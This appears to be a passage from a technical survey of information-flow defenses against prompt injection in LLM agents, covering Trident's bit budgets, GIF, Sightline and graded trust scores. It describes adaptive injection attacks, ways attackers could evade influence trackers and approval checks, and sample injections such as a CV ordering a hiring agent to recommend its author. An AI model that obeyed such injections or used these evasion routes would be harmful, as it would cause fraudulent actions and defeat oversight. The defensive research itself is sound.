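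Under Trident's rules, every such attempt uses up part of σ. *SPA* removes the loop instead. Its planner runs once for each user query and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It gets no feedback from the software that checks the plan, so it cannot keep adjusting a rejected plan until it passes. On later queries, the planner sees its own earlier descriptions of stored results, but not the results themselves. An attacker may still have a small channel from one query to the next, because *SPA* stores results only after a successful run. An attacker who makes Monday's query fail can therefore affect what the planner finds on Tuesday.

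SPA treats a short answer about untrusted text as no more trusted than a long one, so even a yes or no cannot lead to an action that requires trusted input. In tests with a small GPT-5.4 model, none of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded with the flow checks on. The checks also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%.

Trident's budgets cover one task. If an application automatically restarted failed tasks with fresh budgets, ten attempts could give the attacker ten times as many bits. To prevent this, the application would have to keep one total across all attempts.

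### Counting the possible runs

*Trident* proves a limit on how many different plans an attacker can bring about. An observable trace is the record of the planner's proposals, the replies it received, the tool calls that ran and how the run ended. It includes the names of handles but not their contents. Fix the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's review decisions. Then

number of observable traces ≤ 2^(β+σ),

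counting every trace that any attacker text could produce.

The proof compares two runs that differ only in the untrusted data. The planner starts with the same context in both and makes the same random choices, so its first proposal is the same. The free replies are also the same, because they cannot depend on untrusted data. The runs can therefore diverge only when a charged reply differs, so the sequence of charged replies determines the whole trace. The remaining step is to count those sequences.

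The possible sequences form a tree, which branches wherever a charged reply can take more than one value. Suppose r bits remain in the two budgets at some point, and the next reply has d possible values and costs c bits. The pricing rule ensures that d ≤ 2^c. Each branch then has r − c bits left. If every branch leads to at most 2^(r−c) complete runs, the total from this point is at most

d · 2^(r−c) ≤ 2^c · 2^(r−c) = 2^r.

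A finished run counts as one, so we can start at the leaves of the tree and work back to the root, where r = β + σ.

The two answers on the caterer's form have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, or 2.58 bits, which allow at most 6 traces. The form's status adds one bit, which doubles the limit to 12. Only seven replies are possible, because a failed query returns no answers. In another of the paper's examples, the planner sends the form and then proposes a payment, with β = 3 and σ = 2. This run has 10 possible histories, and the limit is 2⁵ = 32. There is one history if the form fails, three if there is no invoice, and six if there is an invoice, since the payment can succeed or fail for each vendor.

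The planner can choose each question after seeing the previous answer, and the limit is still the sum of the bits each answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer followed by a choice among three vendors gives six possible sequences of answers. If the planner asks about the vendor only when the first answer is yes, there are four. The limit has to cover the path with the most bits, so it still holds when other paths ask fewer questions, but it is looser than necessary.

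This addition limits how much information a planner can gain through repeated questions, which the type labels in FIDES cannot do. A planner in Trident could ask 34 yes-or-no questions about an account number and then write the number itself. Trident treats such a number as trusted because it has already counted the answers against the budget. In effect, Trident endorses untrusted information up to a fixed limit. A budget below 33 bits would prevent an attacker from choosing freely among all ten-digit numbers, but with a larger one, the payment policy would have to stop the transfer.

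The limit still holds when the models make random choices. For each setting of those choices, at most 2^(β+σ) traces are reachable, and averaging over the settings cannot raise this bound. The min-capacity from attacker text to trace is therefore at most β + σ bits as long as the random choices are independent of the attacker and the user's reviews are fixed.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

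The theorem requires accurate metadata, though it doesn't require any model to resist an injection. Each tool's metadata must mark which parts of its output untrusted data could affect. For example, the metadata for a search over email bodies must show that those bodies affect which messages it returns, even if the mail server recorded every sender correctly. Such fields are easy to misjudge, as the transaction amounts in the FIDES test show.

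The proofs apply only if the planner sees no timing or other signal outside the monitor and every tool call the monitor allows finishes successfully. They therefore don't cover tools that an attacker can crash. The developers checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean and separately verified selected parts of the Python monitor, including its budget accounting. They left verifying the rest of the implementation to future work.

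The theorem holds the user's reviews fixed, so it doesn't cover attacks on the user. For example, it doesn't limit how convincing an attacker can make an invoice, and the user might approve a malicious payment as a result. A second theorem limits the damage by guaranteeing that every executed call, including one the user approved, satisfies the root policy.

The number of traces also doesn't reflect the values inside handles. For example, a $480 payment and a $4,800 payment to the same vendor have the same trace if the amount is sealed. With both budgets at zero, every attacker text leads to the same trace, but if that trace includes a payment with a sealed amount, the attacker may still choose the amount. Under a $5,000 cap, there are 500,000 possible amounts in whole cents. That gives the attacker about 19 bits of choice, which aren't included in either budget.

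### Tests on ReplanInject

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on what the agent reads, so Trident's developers also tested it on a new benchmark, ReplanInject, which has 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted content that contains the injection. Each task has two attacker goals and four styles of injection, which makes 360 attacked runs per repetition. The developers ran the benchmark three times with each of four models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B.

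The newest models were deliberately left out of these tests because they are trained to resist the kinds of injection these benchmarks use. If attacks fail against an undefended agent, a test cannot show what a defense adds. Even Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 AgentDojo attacks without any defense. The results therefore show how the designs perform when the model inside them is easy to fool.

Trident completed between 54% and 74% of attacked ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. The table compares systems on the two models the developers used with every system. Progent is a defense in which a model writes permission rules and updates them as tool results arrive. These figures apply when the user grants every approval a system asks for.

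| System | GPT-4.1, tasks completed | GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded | Sonnet 4.5, tasks completed | Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 55.7% | 7.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

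CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped nearly every attack but completed few tasks, because most of these tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading untrusted content. On Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals did better than Trident. But in 90% of those runs, the FIDES planner read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's review was the only check.

The hardest tasks for Trident were the 18 in which the content determines which actions to take and how many. Under attack, it completed only 22% to 41% of them, depending on the model. In three other tasks, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a text, and attacks succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs when the user approved everything. In such tasks, the attacker's instruction looks like the ones the user asked the agent to follow.

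The developers read 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed sealed text it could not see. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the quarantined model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too soon. Stronger models would probably complete more of these tasks under the same restrictions.

Trident was also tested with several agents, in a setup where specialists send reports to a coordinator. All the planners share one monitor and one pair of budgets, because separate budgets would let the attacker's influence grow with the number of agents. In 90 attacked runs, the coordinator received injected text once with Trident and 17 times without a defense. The one match with Trident was a set of booking dates that the user had supplied in slightly different words.

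### Approvals and adaptive attacks

Trident requested approval about once per attacked ReplanInject run. The developers also calculated results for an ideal user, who rejects every request that shows the attacker's call. With that user, no ReplanInject attack succeeded, but one AgentDojo attack did, with gpt-oss-120b. The attack was a request to visit a web page, an action the root policy allowed without approval.

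Real users are less attentive. Only 6% to 9% of the requests in attacked ReplanInject runs showed the attacker's call, so users would mostly see legitimate requests and might get used to clicking "approve". The developers estimate that at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed if a user wrongly approved one in ten of the malicious requests.

They then attacked Trident with methods adapted to it, using GPT-4.1. AgentVigil, an automated tool that repeatedly modifies injections and keeps the most effective ones, succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the user approved everything, compared with 80.0% against the undefended agent. The most effective attack, at 10.0%, presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested. A user expecting to approve a payment would then see that payment with a different account. Another attack split the attacker's goal into eight parts to overwhelm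 the user with requests, but the number of requests did not increase. None of the adaptive attacks succeeded against the ideal user.

These tests are limited because AgentVigil ran for ten rounds and changed three templates in each, while a determined attacker could search for much longer. The theorem covers attacks that a search would miss, but the protection it gives depends on the size of the budgets.

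### How large the budgets were

The developers set both budgets high enough that they never stopped a run, so the low attack rates come from sealed text, the policies and user review. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow nearly 17 million traces.

To estimate the effect of smaller budgets, *Trident* replays the recorded runs and counts any run that exceeds a cap as a failure. With each budget capped at 32 bits, GPT-4.1 would have completed 49.0% of attacked tasks instead of 54.2%, and, with every request approved, the share of successful attacks would have fallen from 4.1% to 3.1%. For the other three models, the same caps would have reduced successful attacks to between 0.5% and 1.8% and lowered task completion by 8 to 15 percentage points. The replay may overstate the drop in completed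 tasks, because a planner working under a real cap could check its remaining budget and might submit fewer questions.

The paper also suggests setting the budgets from attack-free runs, so that they cover 95% of the successful ones. This gave influence budgets of 39 to 88 bits and feedback budgets of 10 to 23 bits. Even the smallest influence budget can encode a ten-digit account number, so an administrator still needs a payment policy that rejects unknown accounts.

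Some of the measured influence seems avoidable. In one recorded run, the agent compared two suppliers' offers and paid the one that could deliver on time, ignoring an injected account number. The run used 10.8 bits of influence, 6.0 of which came from the number of records in the payment tool's reply. A tool that always returned one record would have reduced the total to 4.8 bits.

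## Estimating influence inside the model

A payment agent that receives only coded answers misses most of the information in the supplier's thread. Several methods instead let the quarantined model write freely, then estimate which parts of its input influenced the text. If a program uses the estimate only to decide what to hide before the model answers again, an error makes the answer worse. But if the program uses it to relabel the original answer as trusted, an error can let an attacker's text through.

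### Answering again without the untrusted text

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how to reduce label creep by regenerating an answer from only the inputs that influenced it. The model first answers from all its documents. The program then removes the untrusted ones and calculates the perplexity of the same answer without them. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the answer, and it falls as the model gives each token a higher probability. If removing the documents raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ, the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone, and the program labels that answer trusted.

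The label is justified because the model wrote the new answer without the untrusted documents. Those documents still affected whether the perplexity test succeeded, so an attacker might prevent a trusted answer but could not choose its words. In more than 85% of cases in tests on agent conversations, the method gave a more permissive label than a model that predicted the label by introspection.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to tool calls. Before each step, a screener estimates which regions of the conversation matter for that step. The program joins the labels of those regions and hides every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. One version of the screener queries another language model. The other uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. This version multiplies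 the weights by gradients, summarizes the results for each region and feeds the summaries to a small neural network, which reached 81% accuracy on test data.

Zhong and colleagues argue that mistakes by the screener cannot compromise security, because the model's input never includes the hidden regions when it chooses a tool call. With two labels, the input includes either all the untrusted regions or none. If it includes them, the model's next call counts as untrusted, and the policy requires the user's confirmation before any consequential action. The agent blocked every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy. In one test case, however, the injection was in text the user had written, which the labels marked as trusted.

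The screening roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. Without attacks, the attention-based screener reduced task completion by 7.4% and the model-based one by 10%. The agent did worst on Slack tasks, which often require it to act on text from untrusted websites. The summary of the supplier's thread would stay untrusted under both methods, because it depends on the thread.

### Flow as sensitivity to noise

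Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which researchers at Columbia University published in June 2026, estimates how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. A language model turns every input token into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and computes the probabilities of the next token from these lists. GIF models the effect of adding Gaussian noise U, with variance τ in each coordinate, to the embeddings of one span of the input, such as a sentence of an email, while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. The flow from the span to the next token Y is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much information the token gives about the noise.

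Calculating this exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. GIF instead approximates the model near the actual prompt, using derivatives. The Jacobian J records how a small change in each coordinate of the span moves the hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next token. A matrix W turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The Fisher matrix, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, describes how sensitive those probabilities are to small changes in the scores. Together they give

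M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J,

which *GIF* calls the Fisher pullback. If u is a small change to the span, ½ uᵀMu approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the changed and the original output.

The last step replaces the model with a simpler channel that has the same sensitivity to small changes. This channel multiplies the noise by a fixed matrix and adds more Gaussian noise, and its mutual information has an exact formula:

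GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ).

Here I is the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues λᵢ of M give the output's sensitivity along independent directions. If the output is sensitive along only one direction, with λ = 3 and τ = 1, the flow is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

M is too large to compute in full. A span of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 coordinates, so its M has 6.7 billion entries. The system instead estimates the trace of M (the sum of its eigenvalues) by sending random vectors through the model and back. With natural logarithms, τ/2 times the trace is an upper limit on the formula's value and can be used in its place.

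The guarantee in *GIF* requires about 181 random vectors to estimate the trace to within 10% with 95% confidence. Smaller samples are enough to rank the input tokens. In a test on 150 tokens from AgentDojo tool calls, the largest of seven sample sizes gave scores that had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the exact scores but differed from them by about 36%.

### What local soundness covers

The main theorem, which its authors checked in Lean, is

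I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ)  as τ → 0.

The term o(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ. As the noise becomes very small, the formula can therefore underestimate the flow by at most a vanishing fraction of τ. But the theorem does not establish how small the noise must be, or how large the error is at the analyst's chosen τ.

This guarantee is local because it concerns small changes around one fixed prompt. *GIF* states that its analysis does not cover arbitrary changes to the prompt. A global guarantee would have to hold for every text the attacker could write, as an upper bound on min-capacity does. Min-capacity compares all the rows of the channel's table, whereas GIF examines only the area around a single row. Nearly all the points in that area do not correspond to any text, since a typical vocabulary has only about 100,000 token embeddings.

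The theorem also averages over random noise, while an attacker picks the change that is most useful to them. It covers only one next token, so a limit for a whole summary would need a further argument about how the flows to its tokens combine.

### The bits in the hiring example

The running example in *GIF* is an agent that screens job applicants. Its trusted instructions require at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow to the recommendation from the injected instruction, 27 bits from the trusted instructions and 16 bits from the remaining text.

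The comparison shows that the recommendation was more sensitive to the injection than to the hiring criteria, but it does not mean the applicant could choose among 2⁸² recommendations. The figures depend on τ, which the analyst sets. In the one-direction example above, raising τ from 1 to 5 doubles the flow from 1 bit to 2, although neither the model nor the attacker has changed. The formula's result also grows without limit as τ increases, whereas a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits.

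If the agent could only answer "recommend" or "reject", the applicant would have at most 1 bit of choice, regardless of GIF's estimate. A designer therefore can't subtract these figures from an influence budget like Trident's, which counts the answers an attacker could cause.

### How well GIF finds injected text

The developers tested GIF with six open-weight models on the AgentDojo, MSB and AgentDAM benchmarks. Like AgentDojo, MSB contains prompt injections, while AgentDAM tests whether web-browsing agents leak private information. For each tool call, GIF ranked the input tokens by estimated influence. The score was the share of the top k tokens that belonged to the injection or the private data, according to the benchmarks' annotations.

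The table gives the average AUROC at k = 50. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with a violation scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of the chosen token's score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| RTBAS, attention-based | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

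GIF clearly outperformed RTBAS, but a plain gradient did almost as well as GIF. Most of GIF's ability to find injected text therefore seems to come from using gradients at all, and little from the Fisher matrix its theorem depends on. The developers also had GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, pick out the influential tokens. Averaged across the values of k, GIF's AUROC was about 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, at roughly a ninth of the cost. *GIF* describes the method's recall (the share of violations it catches) as near-perfect even without a further check, but its main tables report rankings, not recall.

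Strong influence isn't always harmful, since an honest invoice should influence a payment. GIF therefore passes the one to three most influential spans to a second language model, which decides whether to allow the action. Depending on the model and the metric, this gave 0.97 to 1.22 times the performance of the same model judging the whole run. It also used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB when the model received a single span. The developers leave a formal rule for this decision to future work, so for now it depends on a model that reads the attacker's words.

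GIF needs access to a model's internals, which companies usually keep private. The developers used a small open model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to analyze runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Using a small model makes the method practical for closed models, but the theorem then covers only the small model's sensitivity, not the large one's.

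In one AgentDojo run, an injection told the agent to forward a particular email to an attacker. The agent sent different text to the attacker's address, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the attacker's address to the injection. In another run, an agent wrote a public comment from private notes and left out a home address. GIF assigned the home address zero flow, which *GIF* treats as a certificate that nothing leaked. Later work shows why a zero from a local method cannot certify this in general.

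### Attention as the only route

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives a yes-or-no answer to whether an input reached the output. It studies programs that fill the blanks in a prompt with data, such as a customer's question or a retrieved document. An input reaches the output, by the paper's definition, if the output copies or transforms it, or if it determines something about the output, such as a decision or a selection. In calls from open-source programs, 12% to 14% of inputs did not reach the output, but ordinary taint tracking would still pass on all their labels.

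The theory relies on the structure of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In each layer, attention heads combine information from different tokens. A head at position t gives each earlier position s a weight aₜₛ and passes on a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1. The layer's other operations work on one position at a time, so information from the thread can reach the summary only through attention.

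Xu and colleagues prove that for a single head,

‖∂oₜ / ∂hₛ‖ ≤ aₜₛ · cₜₛ,

where hₛ is the head's input at position s, oₜ is its output at position t, and cₜₛ depends on the head's weights and the current values. If the attention weight is zero, a small change at s has no first-order effect on the head's output at t. By following every chain of heads through the layers, they extend the result to the whole model: if no attention route leads from a span to the output, the derivative is zero. Combining this with GIF's theorem shows that the local flow is then zero too.

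This result alone can rarely rule out an input's influence, because ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight. Heavy attention also doesn't prove that the model used an input, since one attention head can cancel what another passes on.

Low attention to an input also does not prove that the input has no influence. Xu and colleagues construct a head that divides its attention between an input with value u and one other position. The weight on the input is 1 / (1 + e^(−βu)), so it depends on the input's own value. With β = 20 and u = −1, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the input appears to have no influence. If u changes to 1, the weight rises to almost 1 and the output flips.

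### How a confident output hides influence

Gradients can fail in the same way. Suppose that a model chooses between the tokens "pay" and "hold", and that its scores are βu for "pay" and 0 for "hold". The number u represents the input. The probability of "pay" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu)).

With β = 20, the model is almost certain to answer "pay" at u = 1 and "hold" at u = −1. Measurements at u = 1 miss this effect because the sensitive region lies between the two inputs. At u = 1, the gradient of log p is β(1 − p), or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the Fisher sensitivity is β²p(1 − p), or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. At u = 0, the gradient is 10.

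The example also shows how large the o(τ) error can be. With τ = 1, GIF's formula gives about 0.0000006 bits. Noise at τ = 1 makes u negative about 16% of the time, which nearly always changes the answer. The true mutual information is more than half a bit, roughly a million times the estimate. The theorem still holds because it only concerns what happens as τ approaches zero.

Xu and colleagues prove that gradient and Fisher scores contain a factor that approaches zero as the model becomes certain, provided the model's internal derivatives stay bounded. Such certainty is common. In one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave its top choice more than 99% of the probability, on average over the output's first tokens. Such certainty is also likely in short decisions, such as whether to release a payment.

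Another method is to remove an input and measure how the output changes. In the "pay" example, this identifies the input if removing it changes the answer. The method fails when two inputs contain the same information. If two emails both claim that the warehouse has withdrawn its complaint, removing either one alone may leave the summary unchanged, so neither appears to have influenced it. Siddiqui and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem when both emails are labeled untrusted, because it removes them together.

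### Calibrating how many flows to miss

Neither weak attention nor a small gradient can rule out influence, so Sightline offers a measured error rate instead of certainty. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output. For each input, it records three numbers per attention head, which are the average attention to the input, the peak, and the input's share of the head's attention to the prompt. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, which gives 3,456 numbers per input. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines these into one score.

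Three language models label the classifier's training examples by reading each prompt and output. This procedure comes from *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The classifier's weights can be negative, so more attention from some heads lowers the score. This lets Sightline recognize inputs that the model attended to but did not use.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for giving any scoring rule a known error rate. Suppose 999 groups of related code repositories each contain at least one input that truly reached an output. Sightline draws one such input from each group, sorts the 999 scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. It then clears any new input that scores below the threshold.

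If a new group resembles the old ones, an input drawn from it in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of falling below the threshold. In general, with n groups and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier clears few of the inputs that had no influence.

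The old groups and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of Sightline's observations. Inputs within a group may depend on one another in any way.

### What Sightline removed and missed

The main evaluation covered four open models and call sites from 2,103 repository groups that were new to the classifier. Sightline was calibrated to miss 1% of true flows and missed about 1%. It removed 43.9% to 65.6% of spurious flows, which are inputs that ordinary tracking would wrongly mark as influential. The best competing method on each model removed 22.4% to 37.7%. When the calibration data came from a different collection of repositories, Sightline still missed about 1% of true flows and removed 43.8% to 60.1% of spurious ones.

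The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for used and unused inputs. The next two columns give AUROC, in percent, for the most confident fifth of outputs and for prompts with two extra copies of the same content. The last column uses the 1% calibration.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Confident outputs | Duplicated content | Spurious flows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 65.6% |
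| Replacing the input | 80.2 | 87.3 | 91.8 | 22.2% |
| Removing the input | 77.5 | 84.2 | 67.1 | 14.1% |
| RTBAS | 72.9 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 29.4% |
| GIF, over 32 output tokens | 59.6 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 0.6% |

GIF removes almost nothing here because many true flows with confident outputs have scores near zero. Missing at most 1% of true flows requires a threshold below nearly all of those scores, and few spurious flows score below that threshold.

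The miss rate can be low on average but much higher for some outputs. In a separate analysis with the overall rate set to 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows in the most confident fifth of outputs, and GIF missed 27.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest calibrating each fifth separately. With separate calibration and α at 1%, Sightline missed less than 1% of true flows in every fifth and still removed 42.5% to 61.0% of spurious flows.

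Xu and colleagues' tests ranked GIF and RTBAS in the opposite order from the tests by GIF's developers. Each group wrote its own versions of the competing methods, and the two groups used different tasks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their implementations could put competitors at a disadvantage, but say that they ran every method with the same code and selection rules and included a version of GIF stronger than the original.

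The researchers also list limits of the data. The correct answers depend on the labelling rules, and language models filled in realistic values for the prompts because the researchers could not record real ones at scale. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. To test Sightline without relying on the labels, they planted unique names, numbers and links in prompts and found 476 outputs that repeated them exactly. Sightline detected all 476 flows.

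A further test used recorded AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack. With the miss rate set to 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With so few calls, the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

### When the attacker chooses the text

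The supplier's attacker replaces "please wait for the warehouse" with "the warehouse has withdrawn its complaint", which can move the embeddings much further than small random noise would. GIF measures only the neighbourhood of the text that arrived, which may not include any text that would have led to a different payment. A bound on sensitivity would limit the effect of the replacement only if it held at every point between the two texts, and GIF's theorem does not provide such a bound.

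The attacker also benefits from pushing a word's probability close to 1. If an injected email raises the probability of "pay" to 99.9999%, the factor 1 − p is one in a million, so GIF's score can fall even as the attacker gains nearly complete control.

This affects rankings less than bit counts. When only two next tokens are plausible, the factor is the same for every part of the input, so it cancels out when GIF compares spans within one call. GIF's developers tested such rankings, whereas Xu and colleagues compared scores across calls, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. GIF may therefore help point a checker to suspicious text. A fixed limit in bits would be much less reliable, because an attack that produced a confident answer could stay below it.

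Sightline does not depend on the same factor, but its 1% guarantee applies only when new inputs resemble the calibration data. It does not cover an attacker who searches for text that Sightline will miss. If each of 300 wordings had an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, there would be a 95% chance that at least one escaped. An attacker with an open model could test those wordings in private and send only one that worked, which might then escape every time.

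Xu and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations. Their test on another collection addresses ordinary differences between programs but not deliberate evasion. The AgentDojo attacks don't test evasion either, because they were written to fool the agent, not the tracker. Neither the GIF paper nor the Sightline paper reports a test in which attackers optimized their text against the method.

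Even without an attacker, the 1% is an average over call sites. A tracker could meet it by working perfectly at 99% of sites and missing every flow at the other 1%. A company with a single payment agent would not know which kind of site it had. The company could calibrate on its own past calls, but few of these would contain attacks.

Omission is especially hard to score. Suppose the attacker's email makes the summary leave out the warehouse's complaint. Under Sightline's definition, the email reached the output because it determined what the model selected. But the models that produce the reference labels read only one prompt and one summary, so they have no summary written without the email for comparison. In a related test on confident outputs, the researchers found 84 cases in which one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it. Sightline detected 79.8% of these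 flows, compared with 46.4% for removing the input.

A missed flow causes the program to label the summary trusted although the attacker influenced it, which has the effect of an endorsement that nobody decided to make. These misses can accumulate over a chain of calls. In the payment example, a correct result from Sightline would only confirm that the thread influenced the summary. The summary would remain untrusted, and the company would still need some other reason to let the payment agent act on it.

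## Graded trust scores and binary taint compared

A binary label cannot record that a supplier has been reliable for ten years, because it marks the supplier's emails and an anonymous web page as equally untrusted. Researchers have proposed several kinds of graded trust for agents, but the grades measure different things, and attackers can manipulate them in different ways.

### Four kinds of grade

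A reputation score summarizes a source's past behavior. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in agent systems, calls such scores essential because there are too many sources to approve by hand. One store lists more than 34,000 tools for agents. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system that several agents share, every agent starts at 1.0, loses up to 0.03 for each flagged item and can no longer write once its score is below 0.3. The system divides each change by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of earlier signals about that agent. If nothing else affects the score, a new agent can write 27 flagged items before the system blocks it, and an agent with a full score and 1,000 earlier signals can write about 290.

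An attacker can therefore build up a good record first, or take over an account that has one. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the first approach harder. It keeps a separate record for each agent in each field and, for important decisions, uses a cautious estimate of the agent's accuracy. For an agent that has been right all n times, the estimate is n / (n + 3.84), which gives 0.72 after ten correct answers and 0.96 after 100. Scores also move halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. These measures don't stop someone who has just taken over the supplier's mailbox, because it still has its good score.

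A detector's confidence is based on the text itself, which the attacker writes. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, estimated the reliability of statements from signs of certainty or doubt in their wording. A confidently worded false statement scored 0.96.

GIF and Sightline estimate measured flow, which is how much an input influenced an output. Measured flow does not indicate whether the source is honest, and an attacker can search for text whose influence the estimator misses.

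Ordered labels rank sources by trust but don't measure how far apart the levels are. *Causality Laundering* (2026) uses five levels, from lowest to highest: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. Rewording a text doesn't change its level, so an attacker who wants a higher level has to get the text in through a more trusted source. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a case where this is easy. Its three-tier scheme for browser tools rejects any tool without a valid credential, but every tool that registers successfully gets one, including an attacker's tool on the same site as legitimate ones.

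### Combining the scores

A summary of several documents needs a single trust score. Suppose there are eleven documents, the system accepts scores of 0.8 or more, and an attacker wrote the one document that scores 0.1.

| Rule | Eleven documents at 0.9 | Ten at 0.9 and one at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Binary labels with a cut-off at 0.8 | trusted | untrusted |

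Averaging the trust scores lets the attacker's document through. Seven honest documents would be enough to bring the mean up to 0.8, but they give no protection if the quarantined model takes every sentence of its summary from the attacker's text. Weighting each document by its measured influence would help in this example, but the attacker could then try to manipulate the influence estimate.

*AgentAudit* (2026), which averages ten test results to score agents rather than documents, addresses the same weakness with a cap. An agent that scores below 30 out of 100 on security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity cannot score above 30 overall, however well it does on everything else.

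The minimum trust score is safe in the sense that adding documents can never raise it. But it is at least 0.8 exactly when every document scores at least 0.8, so comparing it with a threshold gives the same answer as labelling each document trusted or untrusted at that threshold and taking the join. Using different thresholds for different actions produces an ordered set of labels like the five levels in *Causality Laundering*, where derived data also gets the lowest level among its sources. Each score then matters only for which side of each threshold it falls on.

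The minimum trust score also overstates safety if someone reads it as a probability. Suppose each of three documents has a 90% chance of being honest. The chance that all three are honest is 90% only if the three are always dishonest together, and it could be as low as 70%.

Multiplying the scores gives the probability that all the documents are honest if each score is the probability that one document is honest and the documents are independent. Emails from one mailbox are not independent, because an attacker who controls the mailbox can falsify all of them. The product also falls with each added document, even an honest one, and three documents scored 0.9 give 0.73, which is below the threshold. If the scores are reputations, ranks or flows in bits, their product has no fixed meaning.

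### How misses accumulate

Suppose a tracker misses 1% of the cases in which an attacker influenced an output, and a task involves 20 model calls that the attacker influenced. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

After 100 calls, the chance of at least one miss is 63%. If misses are not independent, the chance for 20 calls ranges from 1%, if the tracker misses either all of them or none, to 20%, if it never misses more than one in the same task.

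To keep the total below 1% regardless of how the calls depend on one another, the tracker would need a miss rate of 0.05% per call. Sightline could not clear any input at that rate with 999 calibration examples and would need at least 1,999.

Sightline's miss rate was 3.9% per episode when Xu and colleagues tested it on an agent under attack. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in 20 independent episodes is about 55%. Taint tracking has no comparable random error. It usually fails because data is mislabeled at the source or follows a flow that the software does not track, and the same failure then recurs every time.

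### What strict labels cost

Strict labels block a lot of legitimate work. In banking tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's policy checks cut the number of completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. They cite a similar result for TypeGuard, an agent framework in Haskell, where the number of completed Slack tasks fell from 15 of 21 to 8. TypeGuard's developers write that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A graded policy that allowed such tasks would let an attacker use the same flows.

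The *PerMIT* paper includes a two-label policy as a baseline on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory. Once the agent reads outside text, the policy marks the session untrusted and blocks outgoing messages. In one configuration with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the policy lowered the average score over seven capabilities from 86% to 47%. The harmonic mean, which is zero if any capability scores zero, fell from 82% to zero.

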